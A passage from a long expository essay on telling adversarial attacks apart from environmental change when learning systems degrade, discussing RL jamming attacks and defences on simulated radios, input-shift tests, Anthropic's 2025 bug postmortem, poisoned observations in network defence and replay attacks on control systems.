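Δ = (expected delivery − observed delivery) / expected delivery

and reports jamming when Δ is above 0.5. If 90% of packets should arrive and only 30% do, Δ is 0.67 and the detector reports jamming. If 40% should arrive and 30% do, Δ is 0.25 and it doesn't. The observed delivery is the same in both cases, and only the estimate of what should have happened separates them.

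Giustiniano and colleagues tested a jamming detector in a laboratory with a sender, a receiver and a jammer. On links that would deliver more than half their packets without jamming, the detector missed fewer than 5% of jamming cases and raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of normal cases. On links that would deliver less than 35%, both error rates rose above 10%, because a naturally poor link looks much like a jammed one.

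Even the lower rate may be too high for an operator who acts on every alarm. The detector measures delivery over a tenth of a second. If it decided separately for each window, a 5% false alarm rate would mean one false alarm every two seconds on average, so the operator would want several alarms close together before responding. The threshold also limits what the detector can find. A jammer that destroyed only 40% of the packets that would otherwise arrive would keep Δ at about 0.4. The experiments covered jammers that destroyed 90% or all of those packets.

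None of these checks can establish intent. A strong signal with poor delivery shows that something is interfering, but the source could be a faulty transmitter nearby or a jammer. This may be enough for a radio operator, because moving to another channel helps in both cases. But an operator choosing between retraining and defending against an adaptive adversary would still need to know whether the interference responds to the radio's choices.

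The radio that Wang and colleagues simulated had no second measurement. An operator of a real receiver might find the cause of many drops without any probe by recording the strength of the wanted signal and of the interference separately. The ratio of signal to interference would not be enough, because either a weak signal or strong interference can lower it.

### Looking at the inputs

Many deployed models have no equivalent of signal strength, but their operators can still compare current inputs with those from before the drop. The agencies recommend this as well as monitoring outputs. The comparison uses a two-sample test, which calculates how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both batches of inputs came from the same source. One common version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of measurements below each value in the two batches and finds the largest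 gap. In the delivery company example, this gap would be large for the distances and small for everything else, which would lead an engineer to the faulty feed.

Such tests become difficult when each input consists of thousands of numbers, as an image does. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of reducing images to fewer numbers before testing. The most effective method overall was to pass both batches through an already trained classifier and compare its outputs. The changes they tested included noise and other ordinary disturbances, as well as alterations designed to fool a classifier. A test that can detect both attacks and ordinary changes is useful as an alarm, but it does not show which has happened.

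Knowing which inputs have changed narrows the search for the cause. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) is about identifying those inputs, for example when an enemy may have compromised some of the sensors in a military network. Testing each sensor separately can miss a careful attacker. If two thermometers hang in the same room and someone replaces the readings of one with its readings from last week, each thermometer's readings look normal, but the two no longer rise and fall together. Kulinski and colleagues therefore test whether each sensor's readings still have their usual relationship to those of all the others.

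A thermometer that had fallen behind a radiator could fail the same test. But the operator would know which thermometer to inspect, and might then see whether it had fallen or someone had tampered with it. Locating a change is therefore useful even when the statistics can't explain it.

Inputs can also change without affecting performance, so a further step is to work out how much of a drop each change accounts for. *Why did the Model Fail?*, which Haoran Zhang and three co-authors published in 2023, does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the factors that jointly produce it. Suppose a model loses 20 points of accuracy after two things change, the mix of inputs and the relationship between inputs and correct answers. The new mix alone would cost 5 points, and the new relationship alone would cost 12. The operator considers both orders in which the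 changes could have happened:

- If the mix changes first, it costs 5 points and the relationship costs the remaining 15.
- If the relationship changes first, it costs 12 points and the mix costs the remaining 8.

Averaging over the two orders assigns 6.5 points to the mix and 13.5 to the relationship. This would be a reason to collect newly labelled examples, since the old answers are no longer reliable. But the calculation only divides the loss among parts of the data, and either part could have changed by accident or through an attack. The operator also has to list the parts in advance. Two changes can cancel out in the measurements the operator happens to examine, as in the mirrored camera example described by Wibowo and colleagues.

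Input tests are less useful for the simulated radio because its inputs are its own recent results. A two-sample test on them would mostly detect the same drop again.

### A decline that came from technical faults

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs, rather than an attack or a change in the outside world, intermittently lowered the quality of responses from its AI model Claude between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses too often.

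Users began to report problems in early August. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline first looked like normal variation in performance. On 12 September, more than a month after the first complaints, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, that it had identified the root causes and put a mitigation in place for each.

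The faults were intermittent, which helps explain the delay. A bug that ruins every response is easy to notice, but one that ruins a small share of them barely changes the average. Suppose a bug lowers a system's success rate from 95% to 94%. The statistic in a CUSUM test tuned to exactly this change would rise by only about 0.001 per decision on average, so it would take around 11,000 decisions to reach a threshold of 11. With the radio's fall to 14%, the test would reach the same threshold in about six decisions. A service with many users makes 11,000 decisions quickly, but the test works only if the service can tell which responses were bad. A failed transmission can be detected automatically, but a bad written answer often can't.

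Under the agencies' rule, a weak and variable decline over several weeks would have suggested drift, which is usually treated by retraining. But retraining Claude would not have stopped the system from sending requests to the wrong servers. Users could also have suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's report, Willison quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and its statement that the reported problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". Users who saw only the answers could not have checked this. Anthropic could examine its own servers and software, and it found three separate faults behind what users had experienced as one decline.

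## The radio experiment that used a defence as a detector

The simulated radio has only its own results as evidence, so its operator may need a probe to find the cause of a drop. Wang and colleagues developed three defences against a jammer and tested two of them as probes in their paper's last experiment. Switching between specially trained policies kept accuracy up under jamming but not after a change in the environment, so the operator could use this defence to tell the causes apart. Imitating the jammer protected the radio far better, but accuracy recovered in both cases, so the recovery did not reveal the cause.

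### The jammer and its cycle

The jammer, like the radio, is an actor-critic agent, and it can block one channel in each slot. The two choose their channels at the same moment. Afterwards, the jammer learns whether they picked the same channel and whether the transmission got through. Wang and colleagues assume that the jammer can infer this from signal levels or from the receiver's acknowledgements. The jammer starts with no knowledge of the rotation or the radio's policy.

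The group had introduced this jammer in an earlier conference paper, by Zhong, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Multichannel Access*. It has a listening mode, in which it picks channels and learns from the results without transmitting anything, and an attacking mode, in which it blocks the channel it picks. For the 2020 experiments it trained for 200,000 slots, until its policy had settled. It then attacked in a repeating cycle:

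1. The jammer attacks, and the radio's accuracy drops. Both agents keep learning.
2. Once accuracy is below 30%, the jammer stops learning but continues to jam.
3. When accuracy climbs back above 30%, or when the cycle has lasted 2,000 slots, the jammer goes silent.
4. The jammer reloads its original policy, retrains for 200 slots while listening, and attacks again.

The jammer stops learning in step 2 because a radio that is performing poorly tries one channel after another, many of them bad. A jammer that learned to follow it would learn behaviour the radio was about to abandon.

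The jammer goes silent in step 3 to keep the radio from learning a new policy that works around the jamming, which it would do if the jamming went on for long enough. When the jamming stops, the radio's old policy works again and the radio returns to it. The jammer has already learned that policy, so it needs only 200 slots of listening before it can attack effectively again.

The accuracy of a radio with no defence and no exploration collapsed as soon as the jamming began. It recovered only for short spells, starting a few thousand slots later. Wang and colleagues attribute these spells to the jammer's exploration, since it picked a random channel a tenth of the time.

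Zhong and colleagues then used a radio that explored in a tenth of its slots (ε = 0.1), which made it harder to suppress. Its accuracy still averaged only 14%, compared with over 85% before the attack, and was 20% or less about 80% of the time. Accuracy was usually near 10%, but they also found a smaller cluster of values around 80%, from the periods when the jammer had stopped. If the jammer attacked for 2,000 slots and listened for 200, accuracies of 10% and 80% would average about 16%, close to the reported 14%.

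Wang and colleagues also tested a jammer that saved power by jamming at most 30% of the slots in each 1,000-slot period. It attacked only when its score for the most likely channel was above a threshold, which it adjusted after each period. Most of its bursts lasted a single slot, and none lasted more than ten. The radio's accuracy still fell to 34.6%, and allowing the jammer more slots lowered accuracy only a little further.

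Blocked transmissions alone cannot explain such a large drop. A jammer active in 30 slots out of 100 can destroy at most 30 successes, but the radio lost more than 50. The radio must have lost the other 20 or more by choosing bad channels after false −1s misled it. Much of the drop therefore came from wrong choices, as it does after a change in the environment.

### Three defences

To test the defences, Wang and colleagues assumed that the drop came from an attack and used the jammer without a power limit. Jamming began at slot 2,000 and the defences at slot 2,400.

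#### Randomised choice

The radio normally transmits on the channel that its actor ranks highest, so a jammer that has learned the ranking can block it. Always using the second-ranked channel would not help for long, because the jammer could learn that too. In the first defence, the radio picks its channel at random, with fixed probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on for the channels ranked first, second and so on. These probabilities are hard to choose, because a radio that nearly always takes its first choice remains predictable, while one that often goes far down the ranking mostly lands on bad channels.

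Wang and colleagues let recent accuracy adjust the probabilities, an idea they took from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method for keeping machines such as heaters and motors at a target. The channel ranked i gets the weight

w(i) = p(i) + K_p(i) · A₁₀ + K_i(i) · A₂₀₀ + K_d(i) · (A₂₀₀ − B₂₀₀)

where A₁₀ and A₂₀₀ are the radio's accuracy summed over the last 10 and the last 200 slots, and B₂₀₀ is the sum over the 200 slots before those. The radio sets negative weights to zero and picks each channel with a probability proportional to its weight. The three constants K are larger for channels further down the ranking, so high accuracy shifts the choice towards channels that the radio considers worse.

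For example, suppose there are only two channels, with p(1) = 0.7 and p(2) = 0.3. When accuracy is near zero, the other terms vanish and the radio picks its first choice 70% of the time. If high accuracy adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.5 to the second, both weights become 0.8 and the radio picks each channel half the time.

The radio makes worse choices when things are going well because the jammer periodically goes silent to study the recovered radio. Erratic behaviour during that time gives the jammer little to learn from.

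Accuracy rose from 14% to 39% when the radio got partial credit for picking good channels that the jammer had blocked, but only to about 30% without that credit. This defence needs no advance training and no knowledge of the type of jammer.

#### The imitation defence

In the imitation defence, the radio trains its own copy of the jammer and avoids the channel the copy predicts. The copy is another actor-critic agent, which gets +1 when it picks the same channel as the radio and −1 when it doesn't. The radio can train the copy without observing the jammer's choices. Wang and colleagues expected the copy and the jammer to arrive at similar policies, because both learn to predict the same radio from the same history. On average, the copy picked the same channel as the real jammer 82% of the time.

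In each slot, the radio checks whether the copy has predicted its first-choice channel. If not, the radio transmits on that channel. If so, it picks a channel at random, taking its first choice less than half the time and favouring higher-ranked channels among the rest. The choice is random because a jammer could learn to predict a fixed alternative. The radio randomises only when the copy predicts its first choice, so the defence sacrifices little performance once the real jammer is failing.

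Accuracy gradually rose to about 90%, close to the 95% that the radio achieves without a jammer or exploration. The result did not depend on the size of the copy's neural network, and rewarding the copy differently changed the final accuracy by less than two percentage points. However, the radio's operator has to assume that the jammer is an actor-critic agent. The copy in the experiment also began training before the attack, so an operator who started training a copy only after performance dropped would presumably wait longer for protection.

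#### Orthogonal policies

The third defence uses two policies for the same environment that share almost no sequences of successful actions. Wang and colleagues call such policies orthogonal. When a jammer has learned to predict one policy, the radio can switch to the other, which the jammer has learned little about.

They measure the overlap by counting transitions. If a policy picks channel a in one slot and channel b some τ slots later, and both transmissions succeed, that is one successful transition of order τ from a to b. The counts for each order fill a 16-by-16 matrix M, with one row for every a and one column for every b. For policies 1 and 2, the normalised correlation of the matrices is

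R = Σ M₁[a, b] · M₂[a, b] / ( Σ M₁[a, b] × Σ M₂[a, b] )

where each sum covers every pair of channels. Suppose that one policy on four channels makes the transitions 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→1, each 25 times. A policy that makes only the transitions 1→3, 3→1, 2→4 and 4→2 shares none of these, so the numerator and R are both zero. If both policies made the first set of transitions, R would be 4 × 25² / (100 × 100), or 0.25.

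To obtain two such policies, Wang and colleagues start with two copies of the trained radio and train them in turn. While policy 1 trains, it explores in 90% of slots, and its exploration favours transitions that policy 2 rarely makes. If the radio picked channel a some τ slots ago, channel b gets a weight of 1 / (M₂[a, b] + 1). So if policy 2 went from channel 5 to channel 6 in 99 successful transitions and never went from 5 to 9, then channel 6 gets a weight of 0.01 and channel 9 gets a weight of 1. Scaling the weights to add up to one gives p_τ(b). The probability of exploring channel b is then proportional to

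1/N + Σ_τ ρ^(τ−1) · η_τ · (p_τ(b) − 1/N) + β · q(b)

where N is the number of channels and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older choices count for less. The factor η_τ is 1.5 if the choice made τ slots ago succeeded and −0.5 if it failed, so a failure reverses the preference and weakens it. After a period of training, policy 1 runs for a short time without exploration, which gives an up-to-date matrix for training policy 2 against it.

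The last term, β · q(b), discourages the two policies from splitting the channels between them. If policy 1 used only channels 1 to 8 and policy 2 only channels 9 to 16, their correlation would be zero, but a jammer could learn both at once, because the radio's last channel would reveal which policy was running. Wang and colleagues use q(b) to record how often the other policy recently succeeded on channel b, and β to set how strongly this draws exploration towards the same channels. The policies then tend to use the same channels in different orders, which is much harder for a jammer to learn.

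In the resulting pair, policy 1 tended to move between neighbouring channels, while policy 2 mostly skipped neighbours. With no jammer present, policy 1 achieved 80.5% and policy 2 achieved 71.5%, compared with about 95% for the original policy. Running them all the time would lower the radio's performance by between 14 and 24 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues advise using the original policy when there is no attack.

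During an attack, the radio checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots and loads the other policy if accuracy is below a suggested threshold of 40%. With this defence, accuracy under jamming averaged about 52%. The defence needs no assumptions about the jammer, but it requires training the two policies before the attack starts.

### Testing the defences in a changed environment

Wang and colleagues at first assumed that every drop in performance came from an attack. They then tested the orthogonal policies and the imitation defence with no jammer, in an environment they changed by shuffling the channel order at slot 2,000. They reported no such test for randomised choice.

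| Defence in use | Accuracy under jamming | Accuracy after the channel order changes |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal policies | Fluctuates around 55%, always above 20% | Falls almost to zero immediately |
| Imitation defence | Converges towards 90% | Converges towards 90% |

With the orthogonal policies, jamming is easy to tell apart from a change in the channel order. Accuracy under jamming stayed above 20%, but the radio did worse than random guessing when the order changed, because both policies had been trained on the old order. Wang and colleagues give the average accuracy under jamming as about 52%, around 55% and 50% in different places, but these differences hardly matter because accuracy after the order changed was close to zero.

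The imitation defence is much better at protecting the radio, but it doesn't help find the cause of the performance drop, because accuracy ends up near 90% whether the cause was an attack or a changed environment. An operator therefore can't treat this recovery as proof of an attack.

Wang and colleagues combine the two defences in one procedure:

1. When accuracy drops, the operator switches the radio to the orthogonal policies.
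2. If accuracy recovers and fluctuates, the operator concludes that there is a jammer and switches to the imitation defence, which protects the radio better.
3. If accuracy doesn't recover, the operator concludes that the environment has changed and retrains the radio with no defence running.

The paper demonstrated the procedure on an attack. The orthogonal policies took over at slot 2,000, and the imitation defence replaced them at slot 10,000. In the earlier tests, jamming began at slot 2,000. If it did here too, the orthogonal policies started at the same moment as the attack, and the demonstration left out the time an operator would need to notice the drop. The paper did not show a complete run for a changed environment, in which the radio would first try the orthogonal policies and then retrain.

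Diagnosis took 8,000 slots in the demonstration. At 52% accuracy instead of 90%, the radio would lose about 3,000 transmissions in that time, although the actual loss is smaller because the imitation defence also takes time to reach 90%. If the environment had changed instead, the radio would have spent those slots using policies that no longer worked before it began retraining.

A diagnosis could probably be much faster. Suppose each transmission has at least a 20% chance of success under jamming and a 2% chance after a change, independently of the others. An operator could count successes over 100 slots and diagnose an attack if there are 8 or more. This test would be wrong at most about once in 1,000 cases, whether the cause was an attack or a change. The 20% comes from the lowest point in the published run and the 2% is only a guess at what "almost zero" means, so an operator would have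 to measure both before relying on such a short test.

Wang and colleagues didn't set a numerical cutoff for when accuracy had recovered. They also plotted accuracy as a moving average without giving the length of the window, which affects how soon a recovery shows up in the plot.

### What the experiment left untested

The evidence for the test is a set of plotted runs in one simulation. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the procedure would give the wrong answer if they repeated it with different random choices or newly trained agents. The gap between 55% and almost zero is large enough that a different result on a second run would be surprising, but it doesn't give an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the test is wrong in fewer than 5% of cases of a particular kind, they would need 59 independent runs of that kind with no mistakes.

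They also tried only one kind of environmental change, which kept the regular rotation and changed only its order. They did not test the procedure on a swap of just two channels, a change in the number of good channels or a gradual shift. They also did not test it on a radio that was jammed while the environment was changing, in which case either of the procedure's two conclusions would be incomplete.

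The group could have checked the test with a different jammer it had already built. In the conference paper, Zhong and colleagues compared the actor-critic jammer with one based on a simpler feed-forward neural network, which predicts the next channel from the last three in its record. They first trained it on only 50 examples of channel choices by an agent similar to the radio, and it predicted the next channel correctly 88% of the time on new data. Against the radio that explored in a tenth of its slots, it was the weaker attacker, most often holding the radio's accuracy between 30% and 40%, compared with about 10% for the actor-critic jammer.

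However, the simpler jammer can adapt much faster. It retrains on 100 examples, while the actor-critic jammer needs to watch the radio for about 10,000 slots to form a stable policy. The orthogonal policies work because the jammer takes time to adapt after a switch, and the radio switches at most once every 2,000 slots. A jammer that adapted in 100 slots might predict the radio well for most of that interval. Accuracy under attack could then be far below 52%, and an operator might mistake the attack for a changed environment. Accuracy could also be higher than 52%, since the simpler jammer did less damage to the undefended radio, but the test was not run against it.

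### Later work by the same group

*Resilient Dynamic Channel Access via Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) appears to be the journal version of the 2020 paper under a new title. Its abstract is nearly identical to the earlier one. Both abstracts present the three defences as the paper's contribution and don't mention using a defence as a detector.

Three of the four authors also took the work further, on a harder task. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, simulated two pairs of transmitters and receivers that share four channels. In each slot, each transmitter picks a channel and one of five power levels, or stays silent. Signals on every channel fade in and out over time, so there is no fixed rotation to learn. In place of accuracy, the follow-up measures the total data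 rate, which is the sum over both pairs of

log₂(1 + SINR)

where SINR is the strength of the received signal divided by the strength of interference plus noise. After 500,000 slots of training, the transmitters reached a total rate of about 8.5. A learning jammer that could block two channels at once then trained for 20,000 slots and brought the rate below 1.5.

The follow-up gives an example of why retraining is a poor response to an attack. When the transmitters retrained while the jammer was active, their data rate swung up and down and eventually collapsed. In one run, the collapse came about 500,000 slots after retraining began. With two of the four channels jammed, the transmitters easily interfered with each other, so they often earned a good reward when one stayed silent. The policy learned to choose silence more and more, until both transmitters were silent most of the time and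 hardly any data got through.

Wang and colleagues saved 72 copies of the policy while it retrained under attack and kept the 8 whose transitions overlapped least. They did this instead of using orthogonal policies because, on fading channels, two policies trained to differ might not both find good channels. The transmitters loaded the 8 copies in turn and used each for 90,000 slots, so that none retrained long enough to collapse. The average rate rose above 5, roughly 60% of the rate before the attack.

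This defence could not replace the orthogonal policies as a probe when performance first drops, because its policies come from 1.45 million slots of retraining under the attack, nearly three times as long as the transmitters' original training. The follow-up also includes no test for telling a jammer from a changed environment. It assumes that the transmitters notice the attack 50,000 slots after it starts.

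The group moved further away from detection two years later. In *Robust Network Slicing*, Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2023) simulated a mobile network with five base stations and 30 moving users, where learning agents divide 16 channels among the users' requests. They proposed an ensemble of five policies "instead of jamming detection". Each base station infers its conditions from the transmission rates it observes, and keeps a table of how well each policy has done in different conditions. It then picks a policy at random, using probabilities calculated from the table to let an opponent gain as little as possible.

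Training rewards each policy e for performing well and penalises it for making the same choices as the others:

R(e) = u − ζ · Σ σ(e′) · ρ(e, e′)

Here u is the reward from serving the users, σ(e′) is the probability of using another policy e′, ρ(e, e′) counts the channels that both policies pick in the same situation, and ζ sets the size of the penalty. Like the orthogonal policies, these policies are meant to behave differently from one another, but they keep learning while the network runs. If one way of choosing channels is best whatever the opponent does, the probabilities shift towards a single policy and the randomness disappears.

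With no jammer, the ensemble completed 95.2% of requests and a single policy completed 94.8%. Under attack from a jammer with a single policy, the ensemble completed 84.9% and the single policy 73.7%. Unlike the orthogonal policies, the ensemble did not reduce the share of completed requests when there was no attack, so an operator could leave it running all the time. The network would then have some protection before anyone knew the cause of a drop. Diagnosis would be less urgent but still necessary, because the jammer reduced the ensemble's share of completed requests by about ten points. Wang and colleagues did not test the ensemble on a sudden, lasting change in the environment, so it is unclear whether it would recover as well as a single policy that retrains.

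No one appears to have published a replication of the 2020 test, and no other group appears to have used it, although a full search of the papers that cite it might turn up an example.

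## When a defence works as a test

An operator who follows the procedure that Wang and colleagues proposed decides between an attack and a changed environment on one observation, which is whether accuracy recovers under the orthogonal policies. The observation supports the conclusion only if four premises hold:

1. The orthogonal policies would still work if the environment had not changed.
2. The attacker can't counter them before the test ends.
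3. A changed environment makes them fail.
4. Nothing except the defence brings accuracy back.

An attack can look like a changed environment if the policies are out of date or the attacker adapts quickly. The opposite mistake is possible if the policies still work after the environment changes, or if accuracy recovers for some other reason.

### Where the premises can fail

Stored policies go out of date. Suppose the channel order shifts slightly every week. The radio's main policy updates after every slot, but the orthogonal policies stay as they were when their training ended. If a jammer arrives six months later, the orthogonal policies fail too, so the operator mistakes the attack for a changed environment and retrains the radio under attack.

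The operator can catch this by briefly running each orthogonal policy while the radio is performing normally. At their unjammed accuracies of 80.5% and 71.5%, checking each one for 100 slots would mean about 38 fewer successful transmissions. A policy that scores far below its old level needs replacing. The check has to come before a drop, because afterwards the jammer could also be the cause of a low score. Once the environment has changed, the operator has no test for the next drop until the radio has trained a new pair of policies on the new channel order.

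The attacker may also adapt to the orthogonal policies during the test. Training makes the two policies different from each other, but not necessarily from the radio's original policy, which the jammer has studied. Wang and colleagues note that the jammer's learned policy can resemble policy 1 more than policy 2, which would give the jammer an early advantage against one of them.

However, the test works as long as it ends before the attacker can adapt. A jammer that needs thousands of slots to learn a new policy is unlikely to spoil a test that lasts 100 slots, but it could spoil one that lasts 8,000. With a short test, the operator can therefore assume less about the attacker, but still can't rule out one that learns unusually fast or has prepared for the test.

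The premise that a changed environment defeats the orthogonal policies is the hardest to defend, because Wang and colleagues tested it on a single reshuffled channel order and many changes are smaller. Suppose the good channels are 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on. The main policy and policy 1 have learned to use the odd-numbered channels, and policy 2 the even-numbered ones, a split that the training method discourages but doesn't prevent. New equipment nearby then ruins the odd-numbered channels. The accuracy of the main policy and policy 1 falls to near zero, while policy 2 stays at about 71%. If the operator uses policies 1 and 2 for half of the test each and pools the results, accuracy averages about 36%, far above the near-zero level that Wang and colleagues measured after their change. The operator wrongly concludes that there is a jammer.

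Keeping a separate record for each policy would help. A learning jammer would normally do some damage to both, so if one policy performs near zero and the other at its usual unjammed level, that suggests a partial change in the environment. A false diagnosis of jamming also does less harm than it might. The operator would switch to the imitation defence, and in the 2020 experiment a radio running that defence still relearned a shuffled channel order, though more slowly.

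Accuracy can also recover by coincidence. Passing interference may stop just after the operator switches on the defence, or the jammer may stop on its own schedule. Experimenters often address this problem by repeating the switch at random times. Suppose the operator divides a period into six equal blocks, picks three at random for the orthogonal policies, and runs the main policy in the other three. There are 20 ways to pick the three blocks, so if the defence made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the three best blocks were the three with the defence on. An operator with hundreds of identical agents could do better by switching on the defence in a random half of them at the same time.

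### The condition for an informative defence

Behind the four premises is a general condition, which follows from Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. For any result of the test,

odds of an attack afterwards = odds of an attack before × P(result | attack, defence on) / P(result | change, defence on)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the result is equally probable under both causes, the ratio is 1 and the operator has learned nothing about the cause. A defence therefore works as a test only if its expected result differs between the causes.

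The imitation defence does not meet this condition, at least when judged by its final accuracy, which was about the same under both causes. Adapting to either cause makes it good protection, but also means its success can't be used to tell them apart. A defence that never worked would be just as useless as a test. The ideal probe reliably succeeds against one cause and reliably fails against the other, so the procedure needs one defence for diagnosis and another for protection.

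An operator can't tell whether a defence works as a test from its results under attack alone. Randomised choice raised the radio's accuracy to 39% under jamming, but Wang and colleagues reported no result for it in a changed environment. Randomised choice would be a good test if accuracy there settled near 5%, but useless if it also settled near 39%.

A probe can meet the condition without being a defence. Retraining is also informative, because it should succeed after a change in the environment and do badly under an attack, the reverse of the orthogonal policies. But it is slow, and it can do harm if there is an attack.

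A probe that separates one pair of causes can also fail to separate another. If the radio's receiver breaks and reports every channel as bad, the orthogonal policies fail just as they do after a change in the channel order. An operator who considered only attacks and changed environments would then retrain the radio instead of repairing it.

### How much evidence a recovery provides

The strength of the evidence depends on the success rates that the operator expects under each cause. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the orthogonal policies succeed in 52% of slots under attack, their average in the experiment, and in 2% after a change. If slots are independent, each success adds

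ln(0.52 / 0.02) = 3.26

to a running score in favour of an attack, and each failure adds

ln(0.48 / 0.98) = −0.71

One success thus outweighs four failures. The score is zero when the share of successes q satisfies 3.26q = 0.71(1 − q), or q ≈ 18%. An operator who initially considers the two causes equally likely should diagnose an attack if more than 18% of the test's slots succeed, and a change if fewer do.

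That cutoff is well below the midpoint between 2% and 52%, because successes are so rare after the environment changes that even a modest number is hard to explain without a jammer. It is also well below the 40% at which Wang and colleagues suggest loading the other orthogonal policy. They use 40% to decide when a policy has stopped working, but it would be a bad cutoff for diagnosis because accuracy under jamming sometimes fell close to 20%.

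Under attack, each slot adds about 1.35 to the score on average, so two or three slots would typically be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1. A real operator would want many more, because the jammer's behaviour comes in long phases and neighbouring slots are therefore not independent.

If the change is milder and leaves the orthogonal policies with 30% accuracy, a success adds only 0.55 to the score, a failure subtracts 0.38, and the average gain per slot under attack falls to about 0.105. That is roughly one thirteenth of the evidence per slot, so the operator needs about 29 slots to reach the same odds, which is still a short test. The greater danger is not knowing that the change is mild. The right cutoff for telling 52% from 30% is about 41%, and an operator who kept the old cutoff of 18% would mistake the change for an attack nearly every time. A longer test would make this error more likely,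 because observed accuracy would settle closer to 30%, which is above the old cutoff.

A test can give a wrong answer by chance if it is short, or because it relies on a false premise. Collecting more slots fixes the first problem but not the second.

#### When attacks are rare

The rarity of attacks weakens the evidence from a recovery, just as it weakens the evidence from a sudden drop. Suppose again, for illustration, that 10% of drops come from attacks and the rest from changes, and that the test gives the right answer 90% of the time whichever the cause. Out of 1,000 drops, the operator would see:

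| True cause | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy doesn't recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Changed environment | 90 | 810 | 900 |

After a recovery, an attack and a change are equally likely. Wang and colleagues' procedure treats recovery as confirming an attack, so at these rates half of the attacks it confirmed would be false. Only 10 of the 820 drops without a recovery come from attacks, so a failure to recover lowers the probability of an attack from 10% to about 1.2%. When attacks are rare, the test is better at ruling them out than at confirming them.

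If the test were right 99% of the time, 99 attacks and 9 changes would lead to a recovery, so the probability of an attack given a recovery would be about 92%. Repeating the 90% test would help as much only if its errors were independent. If the first recovery happened because a partial change left one policy working, for example, a second run would give the same wrong result.

### Choosing between defending and retraining

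The operator doesn't have to be sure of the cause to choose a response. Let p be the probability of an attack after the test. Let L_R be the extra loss from retraining when there is an attack, compared with defending, and L_D the extra loss from defending when the environment has changed, compared with retraining. Defending has the lower expected loss if

p · L_R > (1 − p) · L_D

or equivalently if p > L_D / (L_R + L_D).

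Suppose retraining under attack wastes 3,000 transmissions and a needless defence wastes 1,000. The operator should then defend whenever an attack is more than 25% likely. With the figures from the table, the probability of an attack is 50% if performance recovers, so the operator defends, and 1.2% if it doesn't, so the operator retrains. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would be 75% and the operator would retrain after either result, so there would be no point in running the test.

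On the same figures, an operator without the test would retrain after every drop, because the 10% share of drops caused by attacks is below the 25% threshold. The operator would lose 3,000 transmissions to each of the 100 attacks, an average of 300 per drop. With the test, the operator would lose 1,000 to each of 90 needless defences and 3,000 to each of 10 mistaken retrainings, an average of 120 per drop. The test therefore saves 180 transmissions per drop, so it is worth running only if it uses fewer than that.

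The loss from testing depends mostly on how long the test lasts. When the environment has changed, each slot of testing delays the radio's recovery by a slot, so the radio spends that slot at 2% accuracy instead of 95%. A 100-slot test therefore loses about 93 transmissions after a change. If nine in ten performance drops come from changes, the loss averages about 84 transmissions per drop, and the test is worth running. An 8,000-slot test, the length used in the published demonstration, would lose more than 6,000 per drop, which is far worse than always retraining.

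These losses are invented, and an operator would have to estimate real ones. L_R can be very large. In the group's 2021 follow-up, retraining under attack eventually made the transmitters stop transmitting. There is less evidence about L_D.

#### What a needless defence costs

Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, tested what happens when a defender wrongly assumes an attack. Their agent protects a critical server in an emulated network of 100 machines and 172 links. An intruder starts with a few compromised machines and spreads along the links towards the server. At each step, the agent can isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move the server, or do nothing. Its reward rises with the number of machines that can still reach the server and falls when the intruder takes over another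 machine.

The intruder can also poison the agent's training by falsifying the reports the agent receives about which machines are compromised. In the strongest version, the intruder makes up to two clean machines look compromised and two compromised ones look clean at each step. It picks the false reports that make the agent's best action look least attractive.

The defence tries to reverse this. The agent changes the reported status of each machine in turn and checks whether its best action then looks more attractive. It treats the reports whose reversal makes that action look most attractive as false and corrects them. Without the defence, the defender lost the server to the strongest attack in almost every experiment. With the defence, it lost the server in fewer than 30% of experiments on average, even when it guessed the number of false reports wrongly.

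In the test of a false assumption, the defender assumed two false reports of each kind at every step, although nobody had tampered with the reports. Its corrections could therefore only introduce errors. Even so, the agent learned the best sequence of actions in most runs. In some runs with one of the two learning algorithms, it kept 81 machines connected instead of the best sequence's 82.

Han and colleagues found that the defence significantly slowed training, which was its main drawback, but they gave no figure for the delay. The defence has to check all 100 machines at each step, while the attacker chooses from a list of ten.

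These results probably understate L_D because the network had not changed, so the agent had no urgent need to relearn and slow training did little harm. After a real change, the agent performs badly until it has relearned, and a defence that slows learning prolongs the losses. The imitation defence slowed the radio's relearning in the same way. In both studies, the needless defence did little to lower the agent's eventual performance. An operator estimating L_D should therefore focus on how long the defence delays relearning and how much the agent loses per hour during the delay.

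### A watermark in the control signal

Control engineers have developed probes solely for diagnosis. These engineers are usually concerned with an attacker who feeds false readings to the operator of a factory or power plant. In a replay attack, the attacker records a sensor's readings during normal operation and plays them back while interfering with the machinery. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders who record a security camera's video and replay it during a break-in.

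Replayed readings are hard to detect by passive observation because they are real readings, with the same statistical properties as normal ones. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues point out more generally that passive detection can fail against an adversary who has a model of the system and access to some of its inputs and outputs. They propose active detection, in which the defender uses its freedom to vary what the system does.

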